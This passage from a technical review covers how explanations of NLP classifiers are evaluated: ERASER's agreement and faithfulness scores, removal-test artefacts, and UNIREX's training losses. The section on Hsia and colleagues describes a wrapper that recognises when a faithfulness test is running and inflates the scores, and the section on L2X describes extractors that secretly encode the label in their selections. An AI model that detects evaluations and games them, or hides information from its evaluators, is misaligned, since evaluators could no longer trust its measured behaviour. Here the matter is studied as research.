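| Extractor, words deleted | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Weights, words deleted | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Extractor, only these kept | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Weights, only these kept | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

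No ranking of these words could do better than ranking them by weight, yet that ranking averages only 0.24 and 0.12. The averages are useful for comparing explanations of the same model on the same texts, but they are not scores out of 1.

### Why the scores stay separate

The agreement scores depend only on R and H, so we can compute them without running the model. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on R, the text and the model, but not on H. If we changed the predictor's weights to 2 for "great", 2 for "wonderful" and zero for "Spielberg", the comprehensiveness of the extractor's four words would rise from 0.10 to 0.48, but their token F1 would still be 0.75. If instead a different annotator had marked "Spielberg has made a great film", the extractor's token F1 would fall to 0.20 and its comprehensiveness would not change.

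The faithfulness scores don't use the correct label either, since class j is whatever the model predicted. The annotations do have one minor influence. When DeYoung and colleagues use a single cut-off for a ranking, they set it to the average length of the human rationales in that dataset, which determines how many tokens they delete but not which ones.

Agreement with human rationales could still be a useful proxy for faithfulness if models usually relied on the words that people mark. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether the two are related on e-SNLI, using GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model. For about 400 sentence pairs per model, they measured each explanation's overlap with the human highlights. To measure faithfulness, they counted how often the explanation's top words preserved the prediction better than the same number of random words did. The correlation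 between the two measures was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. Samples of this size would probably have revealed a correlation of 0.14 or more but could have missed a weaker one. Even a correlation of 0.14 would mean that overlap accounted for only about 2% of the variation in faithfulness.

DeYoung and colleagues also give a practical reason for separate scores: the quality of a rationale depends on its use. A doctor looking for the relevant paragraph of a long trial report may only need the model to select what another doctor would have marked. Someone checking a classifier for shortcuts needs to know which parts of the input it used, even if they look odd. For this reason, they put a "results board" on the benchmark's website instead of a leaderboard, and they "do not privilege any one metric". They also published the test sets in full, partly because they did not think it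 was settled which metrics to use.

A single average would hide the difference between the two explanations of the Spielberg review. The mean of token F1 and comprehensiveness for the top four words is 0.43 for the extractor and 0.49 for the ranking by weights, but only one of them reveals the shortcut. Even so, UNIREX later used a composite score to choose between versions of a model.

### What the 2020 classifiers scored

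For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier and explained its predictions with attention weights, input gradients and LIME. Because the classifier is the same, any difference between the scores is due to the explanations. The classifier was built on BERT for five datasets, but it used an older set of fixed word vectors for Evidence Inference and BoolQ, whose articles were too long for BERT. For comparison, the researchers also scored random rankings, averaged over ten runs. The comprehensiveness values below are averages over the bins.

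| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: LIME | AUPRC: random | Compr.: attention | Compr.: LIME | Compr.: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
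| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On MultiRC, attention agrees with human rationales better than LIME does (an AUPRC of 0.244 to 0.208), but LIME scores much higher on comprehensiveness (0.213 to 0.036). Deleting the words with the most attention affected the classifier hardly more than deleting random words. LIME also does better on sufficiency. The classifier's confidence fell by 0.052 when it was given only the words that attention ranked highest, and rose by 0.079 when it was given only LIME's. Choosing an explanation method by AUPRC would therefore mean picking attention, even though LIME does better on both measures of faithfulness.

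Attention has a higher AUPRC than LIME on five of the seven datasets, but LIME has higher comprehensiveness on all seven. Gradients also score higher than attention on comprehensiveness on all seven. DeYoung and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that attention can give plausible but unfaithful explanations. LIME has an advantage in this test because it fits its scores to the effects of deleting words, which comprehensiveness also measures.

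Plausibility and faithfulness do not always conflict. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME scores best on both. This may be because these classifiers relied on much of the evidence that people marked, so explanations that described the classifiers more accurately also matched the human rationales more closely. On FEVER, attention's AUPRC was slightly below that of a random ranking.

The other scores can only be interpreted by comparison with those for random rankings. LIME scored below random on CoS-E with an AUPRC of 0.544, but above random on FEVER with only 0.291. On e-SNLI, keeping only the words that attention ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.583, compared with 0.487 for random words, so attention did worse than random by that measure.

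The AUPRC of 0.506 for attention on Evidence Inference may be an artefact of how software computes the area under the precision-recall curve. It makes this dataset seem to have the largest split between the scores, since comprehensiveness there is −0.002. If attention gives every token the same score, the curve has only one real point, where recall is 1 and precision equals the share of marked tokens, about 0.014. Some programs draw a straight line from this point to a conventional starting point at recall 0 and precision 1. The area under that line is (1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507, even though the scores do not distinguish marked tokens from unmarked ones.

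ferret, a toolkit whose code follows ERASER's definitions, joins the points in this way. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, warn that the method inflates results when scores tie. If DeYoung and colleagues used it too, tied attention scores would explain the 0.506. They would also explain why attention's comprehensiveness and sufficiency on this dataset nearly equal the random ones. The same calculation gives 0.537 for BoolQ, where attention scored 0.525. Real agreement of 0.506 would be surprising in any case, because Lehman and colleagues had found that attention struggled to settle on the relevant passages of these articles even after they pretrained it on the marked evidence. MultiRC and the film reviews are therefore better evidence that agreement and faithfulness can diverge.

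### What rationale supervision did to the extractors

DeYoung and colleagues also tested select-then-predict models, including their own version of Lei and colleagues' model. They trained it once on labels alone and once with an added rationale loss on the extractor. The task score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the other datasets. Each cell gives the result without the rationale loss, then with it.

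| Dataset | Task score | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.920 → 0.914 | 0.012 → 0.124 | 0.322 → 0.285 |
| FEVER | 0.718 → 0.719 | 0 → 0.218 | 0 → 0.234 |
| MultiRC | 0.648 → 0.655 | 0 → 0.271 | 0 → 0.456 |
| CoS-E | 0.476 → 0.477 | 0 → 0.255 | 0 → 0.331 |
| e-SNLI | 0.903 → 0.917 | 0.261 → 0.693 | 0.379 → 0.692 |

On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, both versions scored zero for agreement. The largest improvement from a working baseline was on e-SNLI, where IOU F1 rose from 0.261 to 0.693 and the task score from 0.903 to 0.917. The annotation rules may explain part of the task score gain, since a trained extractor can signal a neutral pair by selecting nothing from the premise. DeYoung and colleagues report that the zeros for MultiRC and CoS-E occurred because training without human rationales broke down, so the improvements there mainly show that supervision kept the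 extractor working.

With supervision, IOU F1 rose on film reviews but token F1 fell. The extractor more often selected something close to a complete human phrase, but its selections agreed less well with the annotators' when compared word by word. Whether supervision made the rationales for these reviews more plausible therefore depends on which score is used to measure plausibility.

Across all five datasets, the task score changed by at most 0.014. DeYoung and colleagues remark that agreement with people did not seem strongly related to predictive performance. Results from a simpler design, which trains one BERT model to find the human rationales and a separate one to predict the label from them, support this. On e-SNLI, its agreement with people (IOU F1 0.704) was slightly better than that of the supervised version of Lei and colleagues' model, but its task score was only 0.733. One reason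 may be that its predictor learns from passages that people marked but has to use the extractor's selections at test time.

None of these models has a comprehensiveness or sufficiency score. DeYoung and colleagues regard them as "inherently faithful" because the predictor sees only the selected rationale, and add in a footnote that this assumes the extractor and predictor are independent. The scores would not have distinguished between the models anyway. Keeping only the rationale doesn't change the predictor's input, so sufficiency is zero. Deleting the rationale leaves the predictor with no text, so comprehensiveness only measures how much higher its confidence was with the rationale than with an empty input.

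For some models, ERASER reports only agreement with human rationales, so it has no pair of models, one trained with human rationales and one without, that both have faithfulness scores. The benchmark made it possible to measure how rationale supervision affects faithfulness, but its baseline results do not include that comparison.

### The scores in 2025 and 2026

The classifiers are now six years old, and we can learn little from their results about current language models. The scores are still in use, and so is the division between plausibility and faithfulness. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists IOU, token F1 and AUPRC under plausibility, separately from the tests of faithfulness. *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for the EvalxNLP software toolkit, also has separate headings for the two, plus a third for how complex an explanation is.

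Researchers also adapt the scores to systems very different from a 2020 text classifier. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) tests a language model system that cites tens of features of a patient's record for each prediction. Deleting all of them would remove most of the input, so the researchers mask the cited features one at a time and report the effect of cumulative deletion separately. As a control, they mask random features that the system could have cited but did not. They also report sufficiency as one minus the size of the change in probability, so that higher is better for both scores. Anyone comparing sufficiency across papers therefore has to check which version each paper uses.

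Recent work casts more doubt on whether different tests of faithfulness agree. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still presents ERASER's two scores as standard, but cites a finding that explanations with the worst sufficiency can score best on a test that counts how many tokens must be removed before the prediction changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that ERASER's own scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

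Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two rationales in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier recognises "must see" and "highly recommended" only as complete phrases, and either phrase is enough for a positive prediction. In a review that contains both, the rationale "must see" is sufficient, but its comprehensiveness is zero because "highly recommended" remains after it is deleted. The rationale made up of "must" and "highly" is comprehensive, because deleting those words breaks both phrases, but it is not sufficient, because neither word is a complete phrase. This reversal cannot happen with the predictor in the Spielberg example, where both scores depend only on the total weight of the selected words.

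## How far the faithfulness scores can be trusted

Claims that rationale supervision made a model more or less faithful usually rest on removal tests such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In these tests, a drop in the model's confidence is taken to mean that it relied on the removed words. But text with words removed differs from the model's training data, and that alone may change its confidence.

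### Text the model has never seen

The toy predictors in the earlier examples gave a confidence of 0.50 when they had no evidence. A real classifier may not, because training on complete reviews does not determine how it handles fragments. Suppose the predictor with weights (0, 4), which relies only on "Spielberg", also lowers its log-odds by 4 whenever the text contains a mask symbol, which testers often put in place of a removed word. This doesn't affect accuracy, because no ordinary review contains the symbol. But masking "great" now lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.50. "Great" therefore gets a comprehensiveness of 0.48 even though this predictor ignores the word, the same score it got with the predictor that relied only on "great".

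Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be for photographs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test picture with an average colour, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

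Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection differently. They argue that, for a single trained model, removing the words undoubtedly causes the drop, but the size of the drop depends on things that nobody expects an explanation to reflect, such as the network's random initial weights. In their example, a BERT model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask symbol, so every score depends on the model's confidence for a symbol that never appeared in its training data.

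### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

The quirk in the toy predictor improves comprehensiveness but would make sufficiency worse. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a system that can improve both. They left a classifier as it was and put a second BERT model in front of it to recognise when someone was running the test. With two labels, this case detector sorts inputs into five cases: a complete text, the rationale alone for either label, or the text without its rationale for either label. The system then responds as follows:

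- It passes a complete text to the original classifier.
- For a rationale alone, it reports a confidence of 1 in the label that the rationale explains.
- For a text without its rationale, it reports a confidence of 0 in that label.

If the detector makes no mistakes, predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stay the same. Hsia and colleagues used the top 10% of tokens as the rationale and tested four ways of ranking tokens, including integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. They reversed the sign of sufficiency, but the table keeps ERASER's version, in which lower is better. Each cell gives the score without the wrapper, then with it.

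| Explanation | Movies: compr. | Movies: suff. | BoolQ: compr. | BoolQ: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

On film reviews, the gains are mostly in comprehensiveness, which had more room to improve. The original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average without the rationale, and already 85.8% confident with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency also cannot exceed 1, because comprehensiveness is at most c and sufficiency is at least c − 1, where c is the confidence on the complete text. On BoolQ, wrapped LIME nearly reaches that limit.

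Random words with the wrapper score higher on comprehensiveness than any other explanation without it. The paper reports identical scores for random words on both datasets, so one set may be a copying error. But the result is similar on MultiRC, where wrapped random words score 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the best unwrapped method.

Nobody would train such a system by accident, and it doesn't show that ordinary classifiers' scores are wrong. Comprehensiveness arguably describes the wrapped system correctly, since the system's confidence does collapse when the rationale is missing, but this doesn't show how the system classifies complete reviews, which is what the explanation is supposed to describe. Training that isn't meant to game the scores could have a milder form of the same effect if it gives a model a reason to treat fragments differently. Rationale supervision might do this when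 training includes fragments, or when a loss rewards the scores directly, as UNIREX's faithfulness losses do.

### Selections that encode the label

Select-then-predict models are less exposed to this problem because their predictors are trained on fragments, but they have a different weakness. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with handwritten digits. L2X, a system that trains its extractor and predictor together, reached 96.0% accuracy when the extractor could select only one pixel per picture, even though one pixel can't show which digit someone wrote. The extractor had identified the digit from the whole picture and encoded it in the position of the selected pixel, and the predictor had learned the code. The pixel's sufficiency is perfect because the prediction depends only on that pixel, but the pixel is no evidence for the digit.

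Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X to catch such codes. It trains a separate evaluator on the true labels and inputs with about half of the features removed at random. The evaluator is never trained on the extractor's choices, so it cannot learn the code. Given only the pixels L2X selected, it was right 11.4% of the time, close to chance for ten digits. Their own system, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections. Its accuracy was 93.8%, and the evaluator's accuracy on its selections was 86.7%.

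An extractor can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Suppose doctors are predicting whether a patient with chest pain will survive, and they first test for troponin, a sign of heart injury. A heart scan is informative if the result is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. An extractor can use the troponin result to select the right image, yet leave troponin out of the rationale. This is the same fault as using a director's name to choose which word of a review to highlight. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the analysis to more cases in which one feature changes the role of others.

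EVAL-X is also easy to satisfy. Hsia and colleagues took a film review classifier's predicted label and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. This method uses nothing about the classifier except its prediction. They counted an explanation as caught if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% below the classifier's 92.5%. The evaluator's accuracy was 61.5% with one highlighted word, low enough to be caught, but 83.7% with ten words and 92.4% with a hundred, which both passed. With access to the evaluator, they could do even better by searching each review for a single word that made the evaluator return the desired label.

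If a classifier labels a review positive because of "Spielberg", the first method might still highlight "masterpiece". The evaluator should accept that word because it is good evidence for a positive label in general, but the classifier may not have used it. EVAL-X therefore measures whether a selection supports a label, not whether it is faithful to the original classifier. For the same reason, an extractor that copies human highlights should do well on EVAL-X, whatever its predictor relies on.

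*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) proposes a more exact definition of encoding, based on conditional dependence: a selection encodes the label if knowing which features it contains helps to predict the label even when their values are known. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation method can make the label easier to predict than the full input does only if the method receives the class as an input. Withholding the class is a limited safeguard, since L2X's extractor does not receive it and still encodes its own prediction.

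### What the sufficiency of a human rationale measures

Researchers also use sufficiency to judge human rationales. If the marked words alone are enough for a confident and correct prediction, one might expect them to be good training material. Kamp and colleagues tested this with their six datasets and four models. They compared the sufficiency of the human rationales for ordinary classifiers with how well a model could learn to mark the rationale tokens and how much supervising its attention improved its classification.

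Sufficiency predicted neither the improvement from supervised attention nor how well the models learned to mark the tokens. Across the six datasets, its rank correlation with the improvement was −0.49 for BERT, which is in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.33). The correlations for the other models were weak or absent. For learning to mark the tokens, the correlation was 0.14 for BERT and −0.09 for Pythia. With only six datasets, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could easily have missed a real relationship.

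Kamp and colleagues then looked at individual texts. They expected better predictions on texts with low sufficiency scores, where the marked words were enough on their own, but found mostly the opposite. For each model, they compared the 10% of texts with the highest scores and the 10% with the lowest, on the tasks where supervised attention had helped most and least. The table shows how many percentage points higher the supervised model's accuracy was on the high-scoring texts than on the low-scoring ones.

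| Model | Task where supervision helped most | Task where it helped least |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62 | 15 |
| GPT-Neo | 75 | 38 |
| Pythia | 9 | 4 |
| ModernBERT | 1 | −7 |

Part of this pattern probably follows from how the score is calculated. Unlike ERASER, Kamp and colleagues measure confidence in the correct label. A score can therefore exceed 0.5 only if the ordinary classifier's confidence in the correct label was above 0.5 on the complete text, which means that its prediction was right. With two classes, a score below −0.5 likewise means that its prediction was wrong. They report exactly these thresholds for BERT on recognising arguments. The supervised model would show the same pattern wherever its predictions match those of the ordinary one.

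Their more general argument, that sufficiency mainly reflects the effect of the surrounding words, doesn't depend on this result. They rename the measure "contextual impact". The same human rationales had positive scores with BERT across the tasks and negative scores overall with ModernBERT, so the score must depend on more than the rationale. In one film review, the classifier was more confident of a positive label when it saw only "the greatest family-oriented" than when it saw the complete sentence, because the other words lowered its confidence.

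The length of a rationale also affects its score. On hate speech, all four models had lower sufficiency scores when the rationale included every word any annotator had marked than when it included only the words they had all marked. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the disputed words were informative. A simpler possibility is that a longer rationale leaves out less of the text.

They also compared models with and without supervised attention. If supervision had taught BERT and Pythia to rely on the marked words, sufficiency should have moved closer to zero. Instead, the scores moved further from zero, became more spread out, or did both. But these are raw scores from different models, which can differ for other reasons, so we can't conclude from them that supervision failed.

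### Retraining and masked training

Hooker and colleagues propose ROAR (remove and retrain), which avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. It ranks the pixels in every training and test picture by importance, replaces the top fraction, and trains a new network on the altered pictures. If accuracy falls a lot, the ranking has found informative pixels. In an artificial test with 16 features, only four of which were informative, Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone.

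But the retrained network can use information that the original network, the one we want to explain, ignored. Suppose "great" and "Spielberg" appear together in every positive review, and the original classifier relies only on "Spielberg". If we delete "Spielberg" everywhere and retrain, the new classifier learns to use "great" and is just as accurate. ROAR would then rate "Spielberg" as unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide importance in this way. This is a serious limitation for anyone checking whether supervision removed a shortcut. A retrained classifier can also learn the codes that EVAL-X was meant to catch, as Jethani and colleagues point out.

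ROAR has its own bias on images. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that blurring maps of pixel importance improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add any information about the model. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71.0% after removing a random half of the pixels and retraining, but 28.2% when the same total area was removed as one random rectangle. ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better explanation, even though neither choice of pixels used the model.

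Hase and colleagues run the test on the model they want to explain, but first train it to handle incomplete texts. To every training batch they add a copy of each text that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, and they require the same label. The model then learns what to predict from little evidence, an ability the toy predictors were assumed to have. This training lowered average accuracy over six datasets by only 0.7 percentage points. When the researchers removed random words at test time, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than with ordinary training.

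The faithfulness scores often got worse. Comprehensiveness for LIME fell from 0.52 to 0.36 on BoolQ and from 0.34 to 0.22 on FEVER. Hase and colleagues plausibly attribute such changes to the unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find words whose removal sends an ordinary model's confidence to 0 or 1. But a model trained on random fragments may also have learned to use more of the words in a text. Removing a few words would then affect its confidence less, so comprehensiveness would fall even if the explanations were as accurate as before.

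In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) varied the masked share from 0 to 100% during training and left half of each batch intact. They found no loss of ordinary performance on 16 datasets. They also tested statistically whether masked texts still looked unfamiliar to the model, and found that masked training largely solved that problem. Neither version helps with a model already trained in the ordinary way, and neither would stop a deliberate wrapper, which can learn to recognise a rationale no matter how familiar fragments are to the model.

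### Why scores differ between models

A more modest remedy is to compare only explanations of the same model, as DeYoung and colleagues did with attention, gradients and LIME. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show why this restriction matters, using two linear models that each add up four features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second, and every feature is present. Ranking the features by weight, largest first, is a perfectly faithful explanation of either model. Removing them in that order lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.75. The second model's output drops by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer features.

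This is a particular problem for rationale supervision, which is supposed to make a model rely more heavily on the marked words. For example, changing the toy predictor's weights from (2, 2) to (4, 0) raises the comprehensiveness of "great" from 0.10 to 0.48. The model has improved, but ranking the words by weight was an accurate explanation both before and after the change.

Edin and colleagues found large differences in real classifiers too. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest comprehensiveness that any ranking could achieve averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score by its possible range:

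normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the exact range means trying every order of removal, which is practical only for texts of about a dozen words, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search for longer ones. Rescaling often changed which model looked most faithful but mostly preserved the order of explanation methods within a model. On news articles, for example, the rank correlation between raw and rescaled comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. They recommend rescaling even when comparing two copies of a model that differ only in random seed.

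Rescaling corrects for the range of the scores, but it doesn't make the fragments more familiar to the model. Unfamiliar fragments also weaken comparisons within one model, since some explanations leave less familiar fragments than others. These comparisons can't show whether supervision changed the model, because they involve only one model.

### Comparing supervised and unsupervised models

Suppose a team trains two classifiers on the same reviews, one with human highlights and one without, and the one trained with highlights scores higher on comprehensiveness. The team can't tell from this whether that classifier's explanations are more accurate, whether it relies on fewer words, or whether it merely reacts more strongly to reviews with words removed.

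A better first step is to compare the supervised model's highlights with LIME's top words for the same model and with random words, using the same number of words each time. If the highlights do no better than random words while LIME's words do much better, the team has good reason to doubt the highlights, regardless of the other classifier's scores. The team can repeat this for the unsupervised classifier and see whether the ranking of the explanations changes. To compare score sizes across the two classifiers, it would have to train both on masked copies, rescale the scores, and repeat the training with several random seeds to see how much the scores vary by chance.

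Tests on complete texts avoid most of these problems. The team can replace "Spielberg" with another director's name, which leaves an ordinary review, and count how often each classifier changes its prediction. It can also use test data in which the shortcut no longer correlates with the label, as Ross and colleagues did with the gray squares. If the supervised classifier changes its predictions less often and makes fewer mistakes on the new data, it probably relies less on the shortcut, even if its comprehensiveness has fallen. Neither test shows whether the highlights are faithful.

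## UNIREX: separate losses for human agreement and for faithfulness

UNIREX, a framework Chan and colleagues presented at ICML in 2022, trains a predictor and an extractor together, with one loss for agreement with human highlights and two for faithfulness. Each loss has its own weight, so the researchers could train models for either goal alone or for both, and score them on the same data. Their experiments include faithfulness scores for models trained on human rationales, which ERASER did not report.

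### What each loss changes

The full objective is

L = L_task + α_c · L_comp + α_s · L_suff + α_p · L_plaus

L_plaus is an ordinary rationale loss on the extractor's scores. The two faithfulness losses are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let CE be the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label, and let R be the extractor's top-scoring tokens. Then

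L_comp = max(−m_c, CE(x) − CE(x without R)) + m_c

L_suff = max(−m_s, CE(R alone) − CE(x)) + m_s

L_comp falls when the predictor does worse without the rationale, and L_suff falls when it does better on the rationale alone. The margins m_c and m_s limit how far each loss can fall. Without m_c, the predictor could lower L_comp indefinitely by becoming more and more confidently wrong about texts with the rationale removed. UNIREX averages both losses over several rationale lengths. ERASER's scores use the label the model predicted, but these losses use the correct label because the predicted one keeps changing during training.

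In the earlier toy review with "great" and "Spielberg", the extractor might select "great". Without the margins, the two differences then add up to 0.67 for the weights (0, 4), zero for (2, 2) and −0.67 for (4, 0). The task loss is the same for all three, so the faithfulness losses move the predictor's weight onto "great". They would move it onto "Spielberg" in the same way if the extractor had selected that word.

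A token is either in the top group or not, so the gradient of the faithfulness losses can't pass back through the selection to the extractor. Each loss therefore changes only some of the parameters:

| Loss | Separate language models | Shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predictor | Encoder and label layer |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Predictor | Encoder and label layer |
| Agreement with people | Extractor | Encoder and rationale layer |

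When the extractor and predictor are separate models, the faithfulness losses never alter the highlights. The extractor learns to copy annotators, and the predictor learns to respond as if it relied on the highlighted words. If the two share an encoder, the faithfulness losses can alter the highlights indirectly by changing the representations that the rationale layer takes as input. Chan and colleagues expected sharing to improve faithfulness because it gives the extractor access to more of the information the predictor uses.

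### Results on sentiment and four other tasks

SST is a collection of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For each configuration, Chan and colleagues fine-tuned BigBird, a language model that can process long texts, three times and averaged the results. The table gives AUPRC and accuracy out of 100. The number of steps for integrated gradients is the number of points on the path at which the method computes a gradient.

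| Explanation | Explanation losses | AUPRC | Compr. | Suff. | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 3 steps | None | 49.9 | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | None | 57.7 | 0.265 | 0.199 | 93.8 |
| Separate extractor | Agreement | 84.4 | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9 |
| Separate extractor | Agreement and faithfulness | 85.8 | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8 |
| Shared encoder | Agreement and faithfulness | 82.6 | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7 |

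The separate extractor trained only for agreement is the cleanest test of rationale supervision here. Its rationale loss doesn't update the predictor, so the predictor is an ordinary classifier, like the one that integrated gradients explains. The extractor's rationales match human ones far better than those from integrated gradients do, but its faithfulness scores are about the same as those of integrated gradients run with three steps. Using so few steps favors the extractor. Chan and colleagues did so to save computation, because some of their systems have to run integrated gradients throughout training. With 50 steps, integrated gradients has almost twice the extractor's comprehensiveness and clearly better sufficiency.

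Adding the faithfulness losses raised the separate extractor's comprehensiveness from 0.142 to 0.319 and lowered its sufficiency from 0.255 to 0.167, while AUPRC hardly changed. The extractor learns from the same loss in both cases, so its highlights should be much the same, and the improvement must have come mainly from changing the predictor to suit them. The method doesn't help someone who wants to know why an existing classifier made a decision, because it replaces that classifier with another. It could help someone build a new classifier, provided that the new classifier relies on the highlighted words when it reads a complete review.

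The effect varied widely between datasets. Each cell gives the separate extractor's result with the agreement loss alone, then with the faithfulness losses added. The task score is accuracy for SST and CoS-E and F1 for the others.

| Dataset | AUPRC | Compr. | Suff. | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.4 → 85.8 | 0.142 → 0.319 | 0.255 → 0.167 | 94.9 → 93.8 |
| Movie Reviews | 94.3 → 93.7 | 0.024 → 0.283 | 0.238 → 0.216 | 95.8 → 94.3 |
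| CoS-E | 76.1 → 76.4 | 0.180 → 0.293 | 0.390 → 0.321 | 64.1 → 62.5 |
| MultiRC | 71.8 → 71.9 | 0.127 → 0.135 | 0.322 → 0.165 | 69.9 → 67.5 |
| e-SNLI | 87.9 → 87.0 | 0.311 → 0.335 | 0.371 → 0.346 | 90.8 → 90.5 |

On Movie Reviews, the extractor trained only for agreement found the human highlights almost perfectly, but deleting its top words lowered the predictor's confidence by an average of only 0.024. This may be because long reviews contain plenty of other evidence. The later figure of 0.283 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.217 across three runs. On e-SNLI, there was almost no gap to close. An ordinary classifier probably relies on many of the words that people mark in those short sentence pairs, as LIME's results on ERASER also suggested. Sun warns that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models, and the e-SNLI results alone would have suggested that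 training for agreement was harmless.

When Chan and colleagues added the faithfulness losses, the task score fell by 0.3 to 2.4 points across all five datasets. One likely reason is that the predictor had to stop using some evidence outside the highlights that had improved its predictions.

### How easily an extractor learns to agree with people

The extractors reached high agreement with human highlights, an AUPRC of about 75, even when only 0.5% of the SST training sentences (about 35) had highlights. Every training batch included some of those sentences, so the extractor trained on them many times. Convincing highlights are therefore weak evidence that the model behind them has changed much.

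Agreement was much harder to obtain without a trained extractor. Chan and colleagues also applied the rationale loss directly to integrated gradients, so that only the predictor could change. On SST the AUPRC was 47.6, compared with 48.1 after training for faithfulness alone. They blame the attribution method, which has no parameters of its own that could learn what people mark. When they added a small trainable network to combine its scores, AUPRC rose to 54.8. The lack of improvement without that network also suggests that the rationale loss did little to bring what the predictor relies on closer to what people mark, although three-step integrated gradients is too crude to rule out a change.

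The size of the rationale layer mattered in the shared-encoder version. A single linear layer gave an AUPRC of 82.6 and a sufficiency of 0.113, two hidden layers gave 83.8 and 0.144, and three larger ones gave 84.5 and 0.154. Chan and colleagues conclude that larger layers trade faithfulness for plausibility. A larger layer can predict what an annotator would mark while relying less on the representations it shares with the predictor. But the evidence for the trade-off comes from sufficiency, because comprehensiveness showed no trend (0.302, 0.323 and 0.295) and the differences in AUPRC were not much larger than the variation between runs.

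### Human highlights as the explanation

An extractor's errors can't explain all of this, because perfect agreement did not produce the best faithfulness scores either. In another set of SST experiments, Chan and colleagues fixed the source of the explanation and trained only the predictor, using the task and faithfulness losses:

| Source of the explanation | AUPRC | Compr. | Suff. |
|---|---|---|---|
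| Integrated gradients, 3 steps | 48.1 | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| Human highlights | 100 | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Words that people left unmarked | 20.5 | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Random words | 44.9 | 0.171 | 0.327 |

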